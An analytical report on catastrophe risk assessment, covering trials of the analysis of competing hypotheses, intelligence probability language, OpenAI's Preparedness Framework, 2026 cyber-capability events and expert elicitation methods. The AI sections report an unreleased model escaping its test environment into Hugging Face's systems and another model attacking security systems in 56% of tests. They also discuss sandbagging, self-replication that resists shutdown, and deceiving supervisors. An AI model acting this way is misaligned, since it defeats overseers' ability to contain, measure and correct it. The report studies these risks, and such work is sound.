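In *Boosting intelligence analysts’ judgment accuracy*, Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018) give a theoretical reason to doubt ACH, which is that it ignores the evidence in a hypothesis's favour. In their example, analysts rate five items from −2 (highly inconsistent) to 2 (highly consistent). Hypothesis A gets 2, 2, 2, 2 and −2, while Hypothesis B gets 0, 0, 1, 0 and −1. ACH adds up only the negative scores, which total −2 for A and −1 for B, so it ranks B higher.

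To see how this can go wrong, suppose the ratings from 2 down to −2 stand for likelihoods of 0.9, 0.6, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1. If the items of evidence are independent, together they are about three times as likely under A as under B.

Mandel and colleagues ran a randomised trial with 50 British intelligence analysts, who had an average of 14 months' experience. Half the analysts were trained in ACH for a few hours, over a half-day, and then used it on the task. The others used whatever approach they liked and were trained afterwards. The task was to decide which of four invented tribes a captured man belonged to. The analysts had twelve facts about him, the percentage of each tribe that shared each trait, and each tribe's share of the population. The most likely answer was the Conda tribe, with a probability of 46%.

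Dhami, Belton and Mandel (2019), in *The “analysis of competing hypotheses” in intelligence analysis*, examined the analysts' written work. Some of the comparison group's totals in the table are smaller because some of its analysts didn't show enough of their working to check.

| What the analysts did | ACH group | Comparison group |
|---|---|---|
| Chose the right tribe | 9 of 25 (36%) | 8 of 24 (33%) |
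| Used the tribes' shares of the population | 3 of 25 | 13 of 25 |
| Scored all the evidence by one consistent rule | 1 of 25 | 4 of 9 |
| Reached a conclusion that matched their own scores | 16 of 25 | 16 of 16 |
| Checked how far the conclusion depended on their assumptions | 15 of 25 | 1 of 25 |

Neither group did much better than the 25% expected from guessing. ACH gives no guidance on using population shares, which determined the answer here. The twelve facts alone fit the Acanda tribe slightly better than the Conda, but only 5% of the population is Acanda and 30% is Conda.

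The trial tested ACH as analysts use it after half a day's training, which isn't quite the method Heuer designed, since only five of the 25 followed the rule of counting just the evidence against each hypothesis. The groups were also too small to reveal a modest benefit or harm.

The same analysts also estimated the probability of each tribe. Their four estimates should have added up to 100%, but the totals averaged 177% in the ACH group and 154% in the comparison group. The ACH group's errors were slightly larger, though the difference could have been due to chance. The ACH group was much better at recognising which facts were useful. Its ratings had a correlation of 0.68 with an objective measure, compared with 0.17 for the comparison group. Since this did not lead to better answers, the weakness probably lies in how ACH combines the evidence. Rescaling each analyst's estimates to add up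 to 100% and then averaging them across all 50 analysts removed 61% of the error.

Because real evidence seldom comes as exact percentages, Karvetski and Mandel (2020), in *Coherence of probability judgments from uncertain evidence*, gave 227 Canadian graduates vaguer material, including background checks that used words such as "likely" and informants of varying reliability. The participants judged whether graffiti was the work of a gang or a street artist. The cases had no correct answers, so the experiment measured only whether each participant's judgements were consistent with one another and with their own reading of the evidence. ACH gave no advantage, and its users tended to count evidence that favoured neither side as support for one of them.

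In an earlier experiment that Karvetski and Mandel describe, ACH users treated two perfectly correlated facts as separate pieces of evidence. This mistake could be serious in intelligence work, where several reports may all come from one informant.

*The analysis of competing hypotheses and expert witness testimony* (Otzipka and Volbert, 2026) reports the most recent trial, which comes from forensic psychology. The 159 participants, all with relevant training, assessed an allegation of child sexual abuse as if the defence, the prosecution side or the court had hired them. Those in the defence role gave more weight to evidence that undermined the allegation than those in the prosecution role, and ACH did not significantly reduce this bias. The comparison group was already using the standard German approach, which requires experts to test alternative explanations, so the trial shows only that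 a matrix may add little to that practice.

### The case for keeping it

Defenders of structured techniques mostly value them for reasons other than accuracy. A matrix gives colleagues a record they can check, and two analysts who disagree can use it to find the item they disagree about. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community*, by Artner, Girven and Bruce at the research organisation RAND, compared a small sample of intelligence reports and found that those using such techniques covered a broader range of possible outcomes. This is encouraging, but the analysts who used them may simply have had more time or more open-ended questions.

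Defenders can also object that the trials are artificial. Dhami and colleagues reply that ACH should do better on a tidy problem than on a messy one, so failing on a tidy one is a bad sign. Their reply is convincing about how ACH combines evidence, but not about its first step, listing the hypotheses. The tribe task supplied all four hypotheses, so it could not show whether ACH helps people think of one they would have missed. An agency could reasonably keep listing hypotheses and searching for diagnostic evidence, but stop ranking hypotheses by the number of marks against each.

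### Words for likelihood and confidence

Analysts also have to report their conclusions in words that readers will understand as intended. In 1951, a US estimate described a Soviet attack on Yugoslavia as a "serious possibility". Sherman Kent, who led the office responsible, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, and their answers ranged from 20% to 80%.

A US directive on analytic standards, ICD 203, now assigns probability ranges to such terms. "Almost no chance" means 1–5%, "very unlikely" 5–20%, "unlikely" 20–45%, and so on up to "almost certain" at 95–99%. A 3% chance is "almost no chance" on this scale but "very unlikely" on the IPCC's. The US scale also has no term for probabilities below 1%, where many catastrophe hypotheses may belong.

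ICD 203 separates likelihood from confidence, which depends on the quality of the sources and the reasoning. Under ICD 203, analysts should not state both in the same sentence, because readers confuse them. The UK's old category of "risks under review" blurred this distinction. Astronomers have tracked nearly all the largest asteroids that come near the Earth, so they can say with high confidence that an impact by one this century is very improbable. Biologists might give the same low probability for a catastrophe caused by a new kind of organism, but with low confidence, and that low confidence would be a reason for research.

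Agencies don't always separate likelihood from confidence in public statements. In January 2025, the CIA said in a single sentence that it had "low confidence" in its view that a research-related origin of COVID-19 was more likely than a natural one.

### A matrix for a list of catastrophes

Analysis of competing hypotheses (ACH) assumes that the hypotheses exclude one another. At Sverdlovsk, evidence against tainted meat as the cause of the anthrax outbreak made a leak more likely. But a pandemic, a nuclear war and the collapse of an ocean current could all happen, or none could, and evidence that the current is stable does not make a pandemic more likely.

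Most catastrophe hypotheses also have little evidence for or against them, so much of the matrix would be empty. Favouring the hypothesis with the least evidence against it would then favour whichever one people had studied least. A danger that somebody invented yesterday would rank above the collapse of the AMOC, because the current's stability over the past 12,000 years counts against a collapse. Heuer's advice to keep every hypothesis that nobody has disproved is sensible for three explanations of an outbreak, but here it would put every catastrophe that is merely possible back on the list.

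The method works better for assessing a single catastrophe than for ranking several. If instruments showed the AMOC weakening, scientists could compare three explanations: a natural fluctuation, a measurement error and the start of a collapse. The answer might persuade a government to stop watching and start preparing, but it wouldn't show whether the AMOC deserved more money than pandemics.

### Working backwards from a disaster

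The CIA's *A Tradecraft Primer* (2009) includes two other methods for studying improbable disasters without asking how likely they are. In high-impact/low-probability analysis, the analyst defines the event, explains why it would matter and describes plausible pathways to it, including triggers such as the death of a leader. In "What if?" analysis, the analyst assumes that the event has already happened and works backwards through what must have led to it. Both methods resemble climate scientists' storylines, but the analyst finishes by listing signs to look for along each pathway.

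The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report described how such an analysis might have gone. Suppose terrorists have flown an airliner into a building. They must have had a pilot who was willing to die, and that pilot must have trained somewhere to fly large jets. One sign to look for would therefore be a suspected extremist taking such training. In August 2001, a flight school in Minnesota became suspicious of a student named Zacarias Moussaoui, and federal agents arrested him. But the CIA's Counterterrorist Center had not analyzed this kind of attack or listed signs of it, and nobody connected the arrest to a coming attack.

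The 9/11 Commission concluded that the most important failure was one of imagination. Yet in 1999 the intelligence office of the Federal Aviation Administration had described a suicide hijacking, though it considered it unlikely. Officials did not go on to work out what such an attack would require and who should watch for it. But the commission had the advantage of hindsight. In 2000, a hijacked airliner was one of many possible weapons, and analysts could not have studied all of them in the same depth.

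Such a list of signs lets a government monitor a hypothesis with little effort. Intelligence agencies call this indicators and warning, and AI developers do something similar when they treat a dangerous capability in a model as a warning sign. A good indicator usually appears before the event and seldom appears otherwise, which gives it a high likelihood ratio. It must also appear early enough for people to respond.

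Watching for signs can go badly wrong. In 1981 the Soviet Union began Operation RYaN, in which intelligence officers abroad looked for signs that the West was preparing a nuclear attack. According to Oleg Gordievsky, a KGB officer in London who was secretly working for Britain, the signs included lights on late in government offices and a rise in the price paid to blood donors. But office lights stay on late for many reasons, and British blood donors were not paid. Officers who doubted that the West was planning an attack still reported the signs Moscow had asked for, which made Moscow more worried.

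An improbable event remains improbable even after a good indicator of it appears. For an analyst who started at 1 in 10,000, the event was still improbable after taking the missing vial equipment into account. Such an indicator may justify a closer look, but it seldom justifies an expensive response.

### Treating one per cent as certain

In November 2001, US officials were discussing reports that Pakistani nuclear scientists had met Osama bin Laden. According to the journalist Ron Suskind, Vice President Dick Cheney said that if there was a 1% chance that the scientists were helping al-Qaeda get a nuclear weapon, the government had to treat it "as a certainty in terms of our response". Suskind called this the one percent doctrine.

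Cheney was right that a 1% chance of a nuclear attack is too high to ignore. If the attack would kill a million people, the expected harm is 10,000 deaths. But the doctrine treats that chance as a certainty, which multiplies the figure by a hundred. If a government would pay $100 billion to prevent an attack that was certain to happen, expected harm justifies paying up to $1 billion to remove a 1% chance of one. Under the doctrine, it would pay the full $100 billion. For twelve such threats, it would pay $1.2 trillion, when expected harm justifies $12 billion.

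The doctrine also ignores the harm the response might do. Suskind argued that it helped lead to the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Many thousands of people died in the invasion and its aftermath, and inspectors found no stockpiles of the weapons it was supposed to remove. The doctrine could not help a government rank its threats either, because it would treat both a 1% chance and a 50% chance as certain.

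## How AI developers decide which dangers to track

The one percent doctrine demanded the same response to every threat, however weak the evidence. Some AI companies use a more graded rule. They choose in advance which dangers to test for, which results would count as a warning, and what they would then have to do. The clearest published rule of this kind is the second version of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (April 2025), which gives no probability for any catastrophe.

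### Five gates and two lists

The framework covers only severe harm, which for OpenAI means thousands of people killed or gravely injured, or economic losses in the hundreds of billions of dollars. An AI capability that might lead to such harm has to pass five gates:

- Plausible: people can identify a causal pathway from the capability to severe harm.
- Measurable: OpenAI can build or adopt tests that closely track the potential for that harm.
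- Severe: at least one plausible threat model (a description of who or what causes a harm, by which steps, and with what capabilities) ends in severe harm.
- Net new: nobody could bring about the same outcome, at that scale, at that cost or with that kind of attacker, using the tools of about 2021.
- Instantaneous or irremediable: people would feel the harm at once, or nobody could feasibly prevent it after the event.

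A capability that meets all five criteria becomes a Tracked Category. OpenAI tests models for it before release and prepares safeguards for when a model reaches a dangerous level. The three Tracked Categories are biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI self-improvement, which means AI that speeds up AI research.

A capability that fails a gate but could still contribute to severe harm can become a Research Category. OpenAI then undertakes to develop the threat model, work on ways to measure the capability, and publish summaries of its findings where it can. The 2025 list has five:

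- long-range autonomy, the ability to carry out something like a cyberattack from start to finish without human direction
- sandbagging, which means performing differently in tests than in real use
- autonomous replication, in which a model copies itself, gathers resources and resists shutdown
- undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or programs that supervise the model
- nuclear and radiological weapons.

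OpenAI's two lists roughly match two of the four responses in triage. The company acts on the dangers it tracks and researches the others. It also watches the tracked dangers by testing for signs named in advance.

The first criterion is fairly easy to meet because it requires only an identifiable pathway, so a convincing story would be enough even if nobody had tested its steps. The fourth is stricter than it looks because it measures change from a fixed date. A company that compared each model only with the previous one might find a small improvement every time and never notice how large the total had become. OpenAI may relax its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection, provided that OpenAI says so publicly, stays more protective than the rival and does not meaningfully add to the overall risk.

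### A biological weapon and a nuclear one

OpenAI gives reasons for its lists but no verdict on each gate. The table reconstructs the verdicts for one danger from each list.

| Gate | A novice makes a known biological weapon with AI help | A group builds a nuclear weapon with AI help |
|---|---|---|
| Plausible | Yes: the model supplies expertise the novice lacks | Partly: a model can supply knowledge, but not fissile material |
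| Measurable | Yes: researchers can test the model's answers and watch novices work with it | No: much of the relevant knowledge is classified |
| Severe | Yes | Yes |
| Net new | Yes, if novices could not have done it with the tools of 2021 | Doubtful while the physical barriers remain |
| Instantaneous or irremediable | Yes: nobody can recall a disease that is spreading | Yes: the harm is immediate |
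| List | Tracked | Research |

The nuclear hypothesis clearly fails only the second criterion, measurability. A government weapons laboratory could test a model's nuclear knowledge, but a private company cannot fully study the question outside a classified setting. A danger's place on OpenAI's list therefore depends partly on what information the company is allowed to see. Because of this limit, OpenAI plans to consult US national security officials.

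OpenAI tracked persuasion as a danger in the first version of its framework, from December 2023, but dropped it in the second. It said that persuasion did not fit the criteria and that many of the problems needed solutions across society. It still prohibits political manipulation with its products and investigates misuse. The fifth criterion, that a harm be instantaneous or irremediable, makes it hard for any slow harm to qualify. If a flood of false messages wore down trust in elections over ten years, the harm would not be instantaneous, and people might never agree on whether it could be remedied. The UK's risk register has a similar gap for chronic risks.

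The gates do not rank the dangers that pass them. A danger that could kill 5,000 people passes the severity gate, and so does one that could kill five billion.

### Thresholds in place of probabilities

Within a Tracked Category, urgency depends on what the latest model can do, and OpenAI sets two thresholds for this. A model reaches High when it significantly increases the risk from an existing route to severe harm, for example by helping a novice make a known biological weapon. It reaches Critical when it opens a new kind of route with no ready precedent, for example by helping an expert develop a highly dangerous new weapon of this kind. A High model needs adequate safeguards before release, while a Critical model also needs them during development. OpenAI's guideline for Critical models is to halt further development until it has specified safeguards that meet a Critical standard.

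This gives OpenAI a question it can at least investigate, instead of asking how likely a catastrophe is, which nobody can answer. The hardest case for the rule came in the summer of 2026. In July, an unreleased OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in a different model, Astra.

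OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) reports that the company had paused one kind of training for two weeks on the models it meant to release and was holding back its largest planned training run, which it restarted on 28 August. On 1 September, the company concluded in *Path to Astra* (2026) that Astra met the Critical threshold and that its safeguards were sufficient for release. *Safety overview* (2026) accompanied the launch on 3 September, 27 days after the first warning.

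A threshold from April 2025 therefore led OpenAI to give up time and computing power sixteen months later. Most risk registers do not have that much effect. OpenAI also acted before it had proof, but it already had test results that pointed to the danger. Without them, "cannot rule out" would have been a poor reason to act.

OpenAI, however, wrote the threshold, ran most of the tests, judged the safeguards and decided on the release. Although the guideline called for a halt, OpenAI paused only some training and continued smaller-scale work under stricter controls. It had also expected to update the framework before any model reached Critical, but on 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, it was still only announcing a revision.

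### What changed in 2026

The first change came in May 2026, when OpenAI published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. The document covers risks of more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. The older framework's definition of severe harm refers to "thousands" of deaths or "hundreds of billions" of dollars in damage. If these mean at least 2,000 deaths and $200 billion, the new thresholds are 40 times lower for deaths and 200 times lower for damage.

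The new document has four categories: cyber offence; chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; harmful manipulation; and loss of control. Manipulation returned to an OpenAI list thirteen months after the company removed it. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory, however, and still expects monitoring after release to work better than testing beforehand. The older framework stayed in force, and in its announcement OpenAI (2026) called it the foundation of its approach to the most serious risks.

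The promised rewrite of the framework came next. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) reported that the company thought the framework no longer fitted the systems it was building. In September, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any training run of this kind on a frontier model. This requirement would apply whichever danger the model turned out to pose, so it depends less on having listed the right dangers.

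OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November, sets out safeguards for three stages: research, use by employees and public release. EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after security incident* (2026) describes tighter containment, wider monitoring and a safety review between stages, but no new criteria for choosing dangers. In the same month, OpenAI rated its GPT-6.2 models in the same three Tracked Categories as before. It rated the larger Astra model Critical for cyberattacks and High for the other two. The changes of 2026 mainly concerned how to contain a dangerous model, and the rule for deciding which dangers to track appears unchanged.

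### The same dangers on other lists

*Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* found capability thresholds in nine of the company policies it compared, including those of Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The companies agree on the broad approach but not on every danger to track.

Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons, one for help with known weapons and a higher one for help with new ones, much like OpenAI's High and Critical. But OpenAI also tracked cyberattacks in 2025, while Anthropic's policy listed them only as something to investigate. Google DeepMind calls its thresholds Critical Capability Levels. It added one for harmful manipulation in September 2025, five months after OpenAI stopped tracking persuasion. These companies had access to much the same published research, so the differences probably reflect their criteria more than their evidence.

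Developers also differ in how they respond to a warning. According to *From Risk Framework to Public Claim*, a comparison on a personal website, Google DeepMind starts with early-warning tests, assesses the risk before and after safeguards, and decides whether to accept the remaining risk. Anthropic puts more weight on published risk reports and comments from outside reviewers. In February 2026 it also gave up its unilateral commitments to pause, so crossing a threshold now commits it to less than before.

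The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, requires signatories to always assess the four dangers that OpenAI's governance framework now covers. Signing is voluntary, but it gives developers a way to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Signatories must also search for other dangers, starting from broad types of harm such as threats to public health, public security and fundamental rights. For each serious risk, they must write scenarios, model how the harm could come about, estimate its probability and severity, and decide whether to accept the risk.

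The Code doesn't require a risk to be measurable, so a company can't leave out loss of control just because nobody knows how to test for it. But the Code does use probability estimates, which OpenAI's framework avoids. Signatories may give these estimates in words, such as "unlikely" with a "high" impact, which is as coarse as a square on the UK's risk grid.

### Why nobody agrees on a method

The Code requires "state of the art" risk modelling but does not define the term. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) reports that there is no consensus on what the state of the art is. The paper draws on a workshop of 22 specialists in AI safety, cybersecurity, risk modelling and governance.

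The established methods of risk assessment come from nuclear power and aerospace, where engineers can list most of the ways a system may fail. Developers can't make such a list for a general-purpose AI system because it can do many things they never planned, and the harm also depends on who uses it, for what, and how well the target can defend itself. Jackson and colleagues therefore describe a capability as a source of risk rather than a risk in itself. For example, a 90% score on a hacking test shows that a model has some hacking ability, but it doesn't measure how many people would use the model for an attack or how much damage they would do.

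The paper compares two ways of filling that gap. The first is to choose a scenario and estimate yearly harm from three numbers:

yearly harm = attempts per year × chance that an attempt succeeds × damage from a success

In a hypothetical case, criminals attack a certain kind of company 100 times a year, succeed 2% of the time and do $10 million of damage with each success, for a total of $20 million a year. If AI doubled both the number of attempts and the success rate, the total would rise to $80 million. AI would account for the extra $60 million, and the same calculation can show which step contributes most.

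The second approach uses a Bayesian network, which represents how the parts of the problem affect one another, to estimate the chance that a threat crosses a limit set by regulators. It handles dependence better than a simple product but needs many more numbers from experts. Some of the people who made each proposal also wrote the paper, and its list of difficulties is more persuasive because they have a method to promote.

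An attack's chance of success depends heavily on whether its steps are independent. An attack with five steps, each with an even chance of success, succeeds about 3% of the time if the steps are independent, but half the time if one underlying skill decides all five. A better AI model might improve every step at once, yet most current risk models assume independence because accounting for correlations is laborious. Five quantities form 10 pairs that might be correlated, and ten quantities form 45.

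The data are also poor. Workshop participants worried that models reach the top of a test's scale, that developers can tune models to do well on it, and that a model may detect that it is being tested. Databases of real incidents seldom record whether AI played a part. Asking experts does not solve these problems, because they need some data to make an informed estimate. To estimate what AI adds, researchers also need to know what attackers achieve without it. This will become harder as AI spreads into ordinary work, because there will be fewer attacks without AI to study.

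Jackson and colleagues still favour quantitative models. They point out that existing thresholds use phrases such as "meaningful uplift", which nobody can apply consistently without a number. They also argue that building a model is useful before anyone adds figures, because it exposes assumptions and gaps in the evidence.

### What "measurable" leaves out

The second of OpenAI's five gates is the hardest to defend. A company can write a test for a danger only after somebody has worked out roughly how it would happen, so the gate favours dangers that researchers already understand. Those dangers then attract money for better tests, which helps keep them on the tracked list. Anthropic acknowledged this in October 2024, when it left persuasion out of its commitments because it did not yet consider the capability well enough understood.

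But OpenAI needs some test of this kind. A promise to stop training once a model can escape human control means little if nobody can tell when a model has reached that point. OpenAI created the Research Categories for dangers that fail the test, and it lists a possible response to each. For instance, if evaluators suspect sandbagging, they should find a way around it or assume a cautious upper limit on the model's ability. Autonomous replication could move to the tracked list once its threat model is mature enough.

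This reply is only partly convincing. A Research Category has no High or Critical threshold and no deadline for finishing the research. In May 2026, OpenAI still described its tiers for loss of control as exploratory, except those for self-improvement.

The breach at Hugging Face followed in July. The damage was far below OpenAI's definition of severe harm, but the model's behaviour fell largely under two Research Categories, long-range autonomy and undermining safeguards. OpenAI had warned in its 2025 framework that a model able to get past isolation and monitoring could compromise the company's ability to manage every other risk. Like the aviation officials who described a suicide hijacking in 1999, it had imagined the event but not prepared well enough for it. Constantin reports that Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, said nobody was monitoring the model because the company had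 underestimated what it could do.

OpenAI then built a test based on the accident. It gave models extremely hard or impossible tasks and watched whether they would attack the surrounding security systems instead. OpenAI reported in September that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, attempted such attacks in 56% of the tests and Astra never did. A danger that is hard to measure can therefore become measurable, but in this case OpenAI learned what to test only after a real breach. Astra's result is also weaker evidence than it looks, because a model that recognises a test may behave well only during the test.

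Sandbagging is a more basic problem for the gate. If a model hides its ability in a biology test, evaluators will record a low score and believe they have measured the danger. All three Tracked Categories therefore rely on progress in a Research Category. It is sensible to require that a danger be measurable before giving it an automatic trigger, but research funding should generally favor dangers that are harder to measure.

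### A trial with novices

Measurement can still test one step of a hypothesis directly, which the earlier methods mostly could not do. In *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026), Hong and colleagues tested the step from AI advice to practical laboratory skill. Between June and August 2025, they randomly divided 153 novices into two groups, one that could use AI models and one that had only the internet. Both groups worked on the same five tasks in a real laboratory.

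Four of the 77 people in the AI group completed the core set of tasks, as did five of the 76 in the other group. The difference was not statistically significant. The AI group had the higher success rate on four of the five individual tasks. On one of these, 69% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55% of the other group, though that difference could also have been due to chance. When the researchers pooled the tasks, their best estimate was that AI help made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

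The trial should lower confidence in the hypothesis, but not by much. It counts against the claim that models of that generation could turn novices into competent laboratory workers. It can't exclude a moderate effect, because so few people finished. Even if ten people had finished in the AI group and five in the other, the difference would not have been statistically significant. The trial also included no experts, so it has no bearing on OpenAI's Critical threshold for biology. If the true effect is 1.4, OpenAI's wording leaves unclear whether that counts as the "meaningful" assistance that qualifies a model as High.

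As a measure of what the models could do, the result was probably out of date by the time it was published. The trial took place in mid-2025, OpenAI was rating its newest models High for biological and chemical weapons by November, and the result came out in February 2026. Part of the finding may last longer. If novices failed because they lacked practical skill rather than information, improved written advice will help them only so much. Repeating the trial with current models would show whether that is true, but it would take another few months, during which the models would improve again.

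### A test on a simulated network

The second result went the other way. In December 2026 the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date*. A cyber range is a simulated computer network for practising attack and defence. This one imitated a well-protected company, and its designers had not planted any way in. Both models took it over without human help in every run that they completed, which GPT-5.6 Sol had never done. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. This matters for the "net new" gate because OpenAI counts an old kind of attack as new if AI makes it cheap enough.

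The institute says the result supports OpenAI's Critical rating. A model meets OpenAI's Critical threshold for cyberattacks if it can either find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without human intervention, or plan and carry out new kinds of attack on a protected target from only a general goal. OpenAI's own case rested largely on the first condition. Astra had scored 100% on a public test, but OpenAI suspected that some of the answers were in the training data, so it built a second test from newer flaws and had experts examine the model. The institute's network test bears more directly on the second condition, and the institute, unlike OpenAI, does not sell the model.

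The test conditions favoured the attacker. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than the institute intended. The result is strong evidence that the models have the capability, but it tells us little about how often criminals could get them to use it or how much harm would follow. It moves the cyber hypothesis up the ranking and leaves less reason to spend money on testing whether the capability exists. That money could go to safeguards and to repairing real networks.

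OpenAI sets separate thresholds for each category of danger and has no common scale for comparing them. Rating a model Critical for cyberattacks and High for biological weapons therefore does not rank cyberattacks as the greater danger. A High danger from biological weapons might carry more expected harm than a Critical danger from cyberattacks.

This result should also last longer than the one from the biology trial, because a finding that a model can do something holds until the defences improve, while a finding that a model can't do something stops applying when a better model arrives. The test itself has become outdated faster. No model had beaten the institute's small, weakly defended network until April 2026, but eight months later two models had beaten its hardest one, so the institute will need a harder network to distinguish the next model from these two.

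## What structured expert judgement adds

Probability could provide the common scale that OpenAI's thresholds lack, but for events without precedent the probabilities have to come from people's judgement. An analyst can ask an expert for a number or follow a procedure for structured expert elicitation. Three of these procedures are widely used, and they differ mainly in whether the experts talk to each other and whether they are tested.

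### Delphi, IDEA and Cooke's model

Researchers at the RAND Corporation developed Delphi in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire separately and explain their answers. The organisers send everyone a summary of the answers and reasons, without names, and each expert can then revise their answers. This continues for a set number of rounds or until the answers stop changing. Anonymity keeps a famous professor from swaying the group by reputation, and reading the others' reasons helps experts notice when they have misread a question.

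The Delphi method often brings experts' estimates closer together without necessarily making them more accurate. In an early trial that Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, seven experts estimated how many atomic bombs an enemy would need to cut American arms production by a set amount. Their first answers ranged from 50 to 5,000 and their last from 167 to 360. Nobody could check whether the narrower range contained the right number.

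The IDEA protocol (investigate, discuss, estimate, aggregate), which the ecologist Mark Burgman and colleagues developed in Australia, adds open discussion. Each expert first studies the question and privately gives a lowest plausible value, a highest plausible value, a best guess, and a percentage for how sure they are that the range contains the true value. The group then sees all the answers and discusses why they differ, with a facilitator to keep anyone from dominating. Each expert then makes a second private estimate, and the organisers average these without asking the experts to agree.

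Before averaging, the organisers convert the ranges to the same confidence level. Suppose an expert's best guess is 20, and the expert is 60% sure that the true value lies between 10 and 30. The organisers can stretch this to a 90% range by multiplying each endpoint's distance from the best guess by 90/60, which gives 5 to 35.

Averaging counts a good judge and a bad one equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke designed his "classical model" to avoid this by testing the experts first. They answer calibration questions, to which the organisers know the answers and the experts don't. For each question, an expert gives three values: one that the truth has a 5% chance of falling below, one with a 50% chance and one with a 95% chance. The expert's weight is then

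weight = calibration × information

The three values divide the possible answers into four bins. If the expert is well calibrated, the truth should land in these bins 5%, 45%, 45% and 5% of the time. The organisers compare these shares (p₁ to p₄) with the shares they observe over N questions (s₁ to s₄) by computing

2N × Σ sᵢ ln(sᵢ/pᵢ)

This is zero for a perfect match and grows as the match gets worse. The calibration score is the probability that a perfectly calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by chance. Statisticians look it up in a table of the chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. Information measures how narrow the expert's ranges are compared with an even spread over all plausible values. An expert whose calibration score falls below a chosen cut-off gets no weight.

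In this invented example, three experts each answer ten calibration questions. The calibration scores follow from the formula, and the information scores are assumed.

| Expert | True answers in each of the four bins | Calibration | Information | Weight | Share of total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, moderate ranges | 1, 4, 4, 1 | 0.83 | 1.0 | 0.83 | 83% |
| B, narrow ranges | 3, 2, 2, 3 | 0.0018 | 2.0 | 0.0036 | 0.4% |
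| C, very wide ranges | 0, 5, 5, 0 | 0.55 | 0.3 | 0.17 | 17% |

The truth fell outside Expert B's ranges six times in ten, even though B sounds the most precise. Suppose the three experts now estimate a dam's chance of failure at 2%, 20% and 5%. A plain average is 9%, but Cooke's method gives about 2.6% because it gives B almost no weight.

The scores are sensitive to individual answers when there are few questions. If two of B's six misses, one at each end of the range, had landed inside it, B's calibration would have been 0.10 instead of 0.0018, and B's share of the total would have risen from 0.4% to about 17%.

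Abigail Colson and Cooke tested the model in 2017 on 33 earlier studies, using some of each study's calibration questions to set the weights and the rest to check them. Performance weights scored higher than equal weights in 26 of the 33 studies, on an index that multiplies calibration by information. This is good evidence that testing experts is worthwhile, but the gain came from narrower ranges, and equal weights were slightly better calibrated on the questions held back.

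### Borrowing skill from easier questions

Cooke's model needs questions with known answers to test experts, but no catastrophe of the relevant kind has happened. The Atlantic circulation has not collapsed in modern times, and no AI system has killed a million people. An organiser can only test experts on easier questions and assume that their skill carries over to catastrophes.

The assumption is fairly safe when the easier questions resemble the real one. Jonathan Bamber and colleagues used Cooke's model in a 2019 study that asked 22 specialists how much the ice sheets would add to sea level by 2100. For 5°C of warming, the median was 51 centimetres, with a 5% chance of more than 178 centimetres. Someone who can judge recent ice loss well probably has some insight into future loss. But an ice sheet could also start to disintegrate in a way that recent measurements don't reflect, and a good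 score on questions about those measurements would then be much weaker evidence of that insight.

The problem is worse for events that either happen or don't. *From trends to optimized forecasts* (2026) notes that nobody can establish how reliable an estimate of climate tipping is until the transition has occurred. It also warns against judging a warning method only by the systems that did tip. If 10 of 1,000 systems will collapse, and a warning sign appears in 9 of those 10 but also in 30% of the stable ones, there are 297 false alarms, and a system that shows the sign has only about a 3% chance of collapsing. Similarly, an expert who predicted the last three disasters may also have predicted thirty others that never happened.

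Skill at forecasting very small probabilities is especially hard to demonstrate. Suppose one forecaster gives each of 100 unrelated disasters a 1% chance, another gives each a 0.1% chance, and none of the disasters happens. The likelihood ratio in favour of the second forecaster is only about 2.5.

### Ranges for five climate tipping events

If nobody can score the experts, an organiser can at least let them admit how little they know. Kriegler, Hall and colleagues (2009), in *Imprecise probability assessment of tipping points in the climate system*, asked for imprecise probabilities, or ranges. Between October 2005 and April 2006, 52 climate scientists completed a computer questionnaire, and 43 of them gave probabilities. The questionnaire covered seven events. The scientists considered two of them, a dieback of northern forests and a decline in the carbon that the oceans absorb, more speculative,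 and Kriegler and colleagues left those to an appendix. The main analysis deals with the other five:

- a near-shutdown of the AMOC, the Atlantic current system
- the melting of the Greenland ice sheet until Greenland is largely free of ice
- the disintegration of the West Antarctic ice sheet, leaving an archipelago
- the loss of at least half the Amazon rainforest to drier kinds of vegetation
- a lasting shift towards El Niño conditions in the Pacific.

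The scientists judged whether warming before 2200 would trigger each event, meaning start it or make it inevitable. An ice sheet may take many centuries to melt, so asking only whether it would be gone by 2200 would have overlooked melting that had already become inevitable.

A range is defined by the bets a person would accept. A scientist whose range for an AMOC shutdown is 0.2 to 0.6 would pay up to 20 cents for a ticket that pays $1 if the shutdown happens, would sell the ticket for 60 cents or more, and would refuse to trade at any price in between. Someone who knows nothing about the question should give a range of 0 to 1 and not trade at all. A third of the ranges covered at least half of the scale from 0 to 1.

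The questionnaire also included measures against overconfidence. In one, described by Lam and Majszak in *Climate tipping points and expert judgment*, the scientists had to imagine a colleague twenty years in the future judging their work. This encouraged wider ranges, but it also made the scientists more likely to understate a danger than to overstate it. They could revise their answers after seeing everyone's results, as in Delphi, but nobody pressed them to agree.

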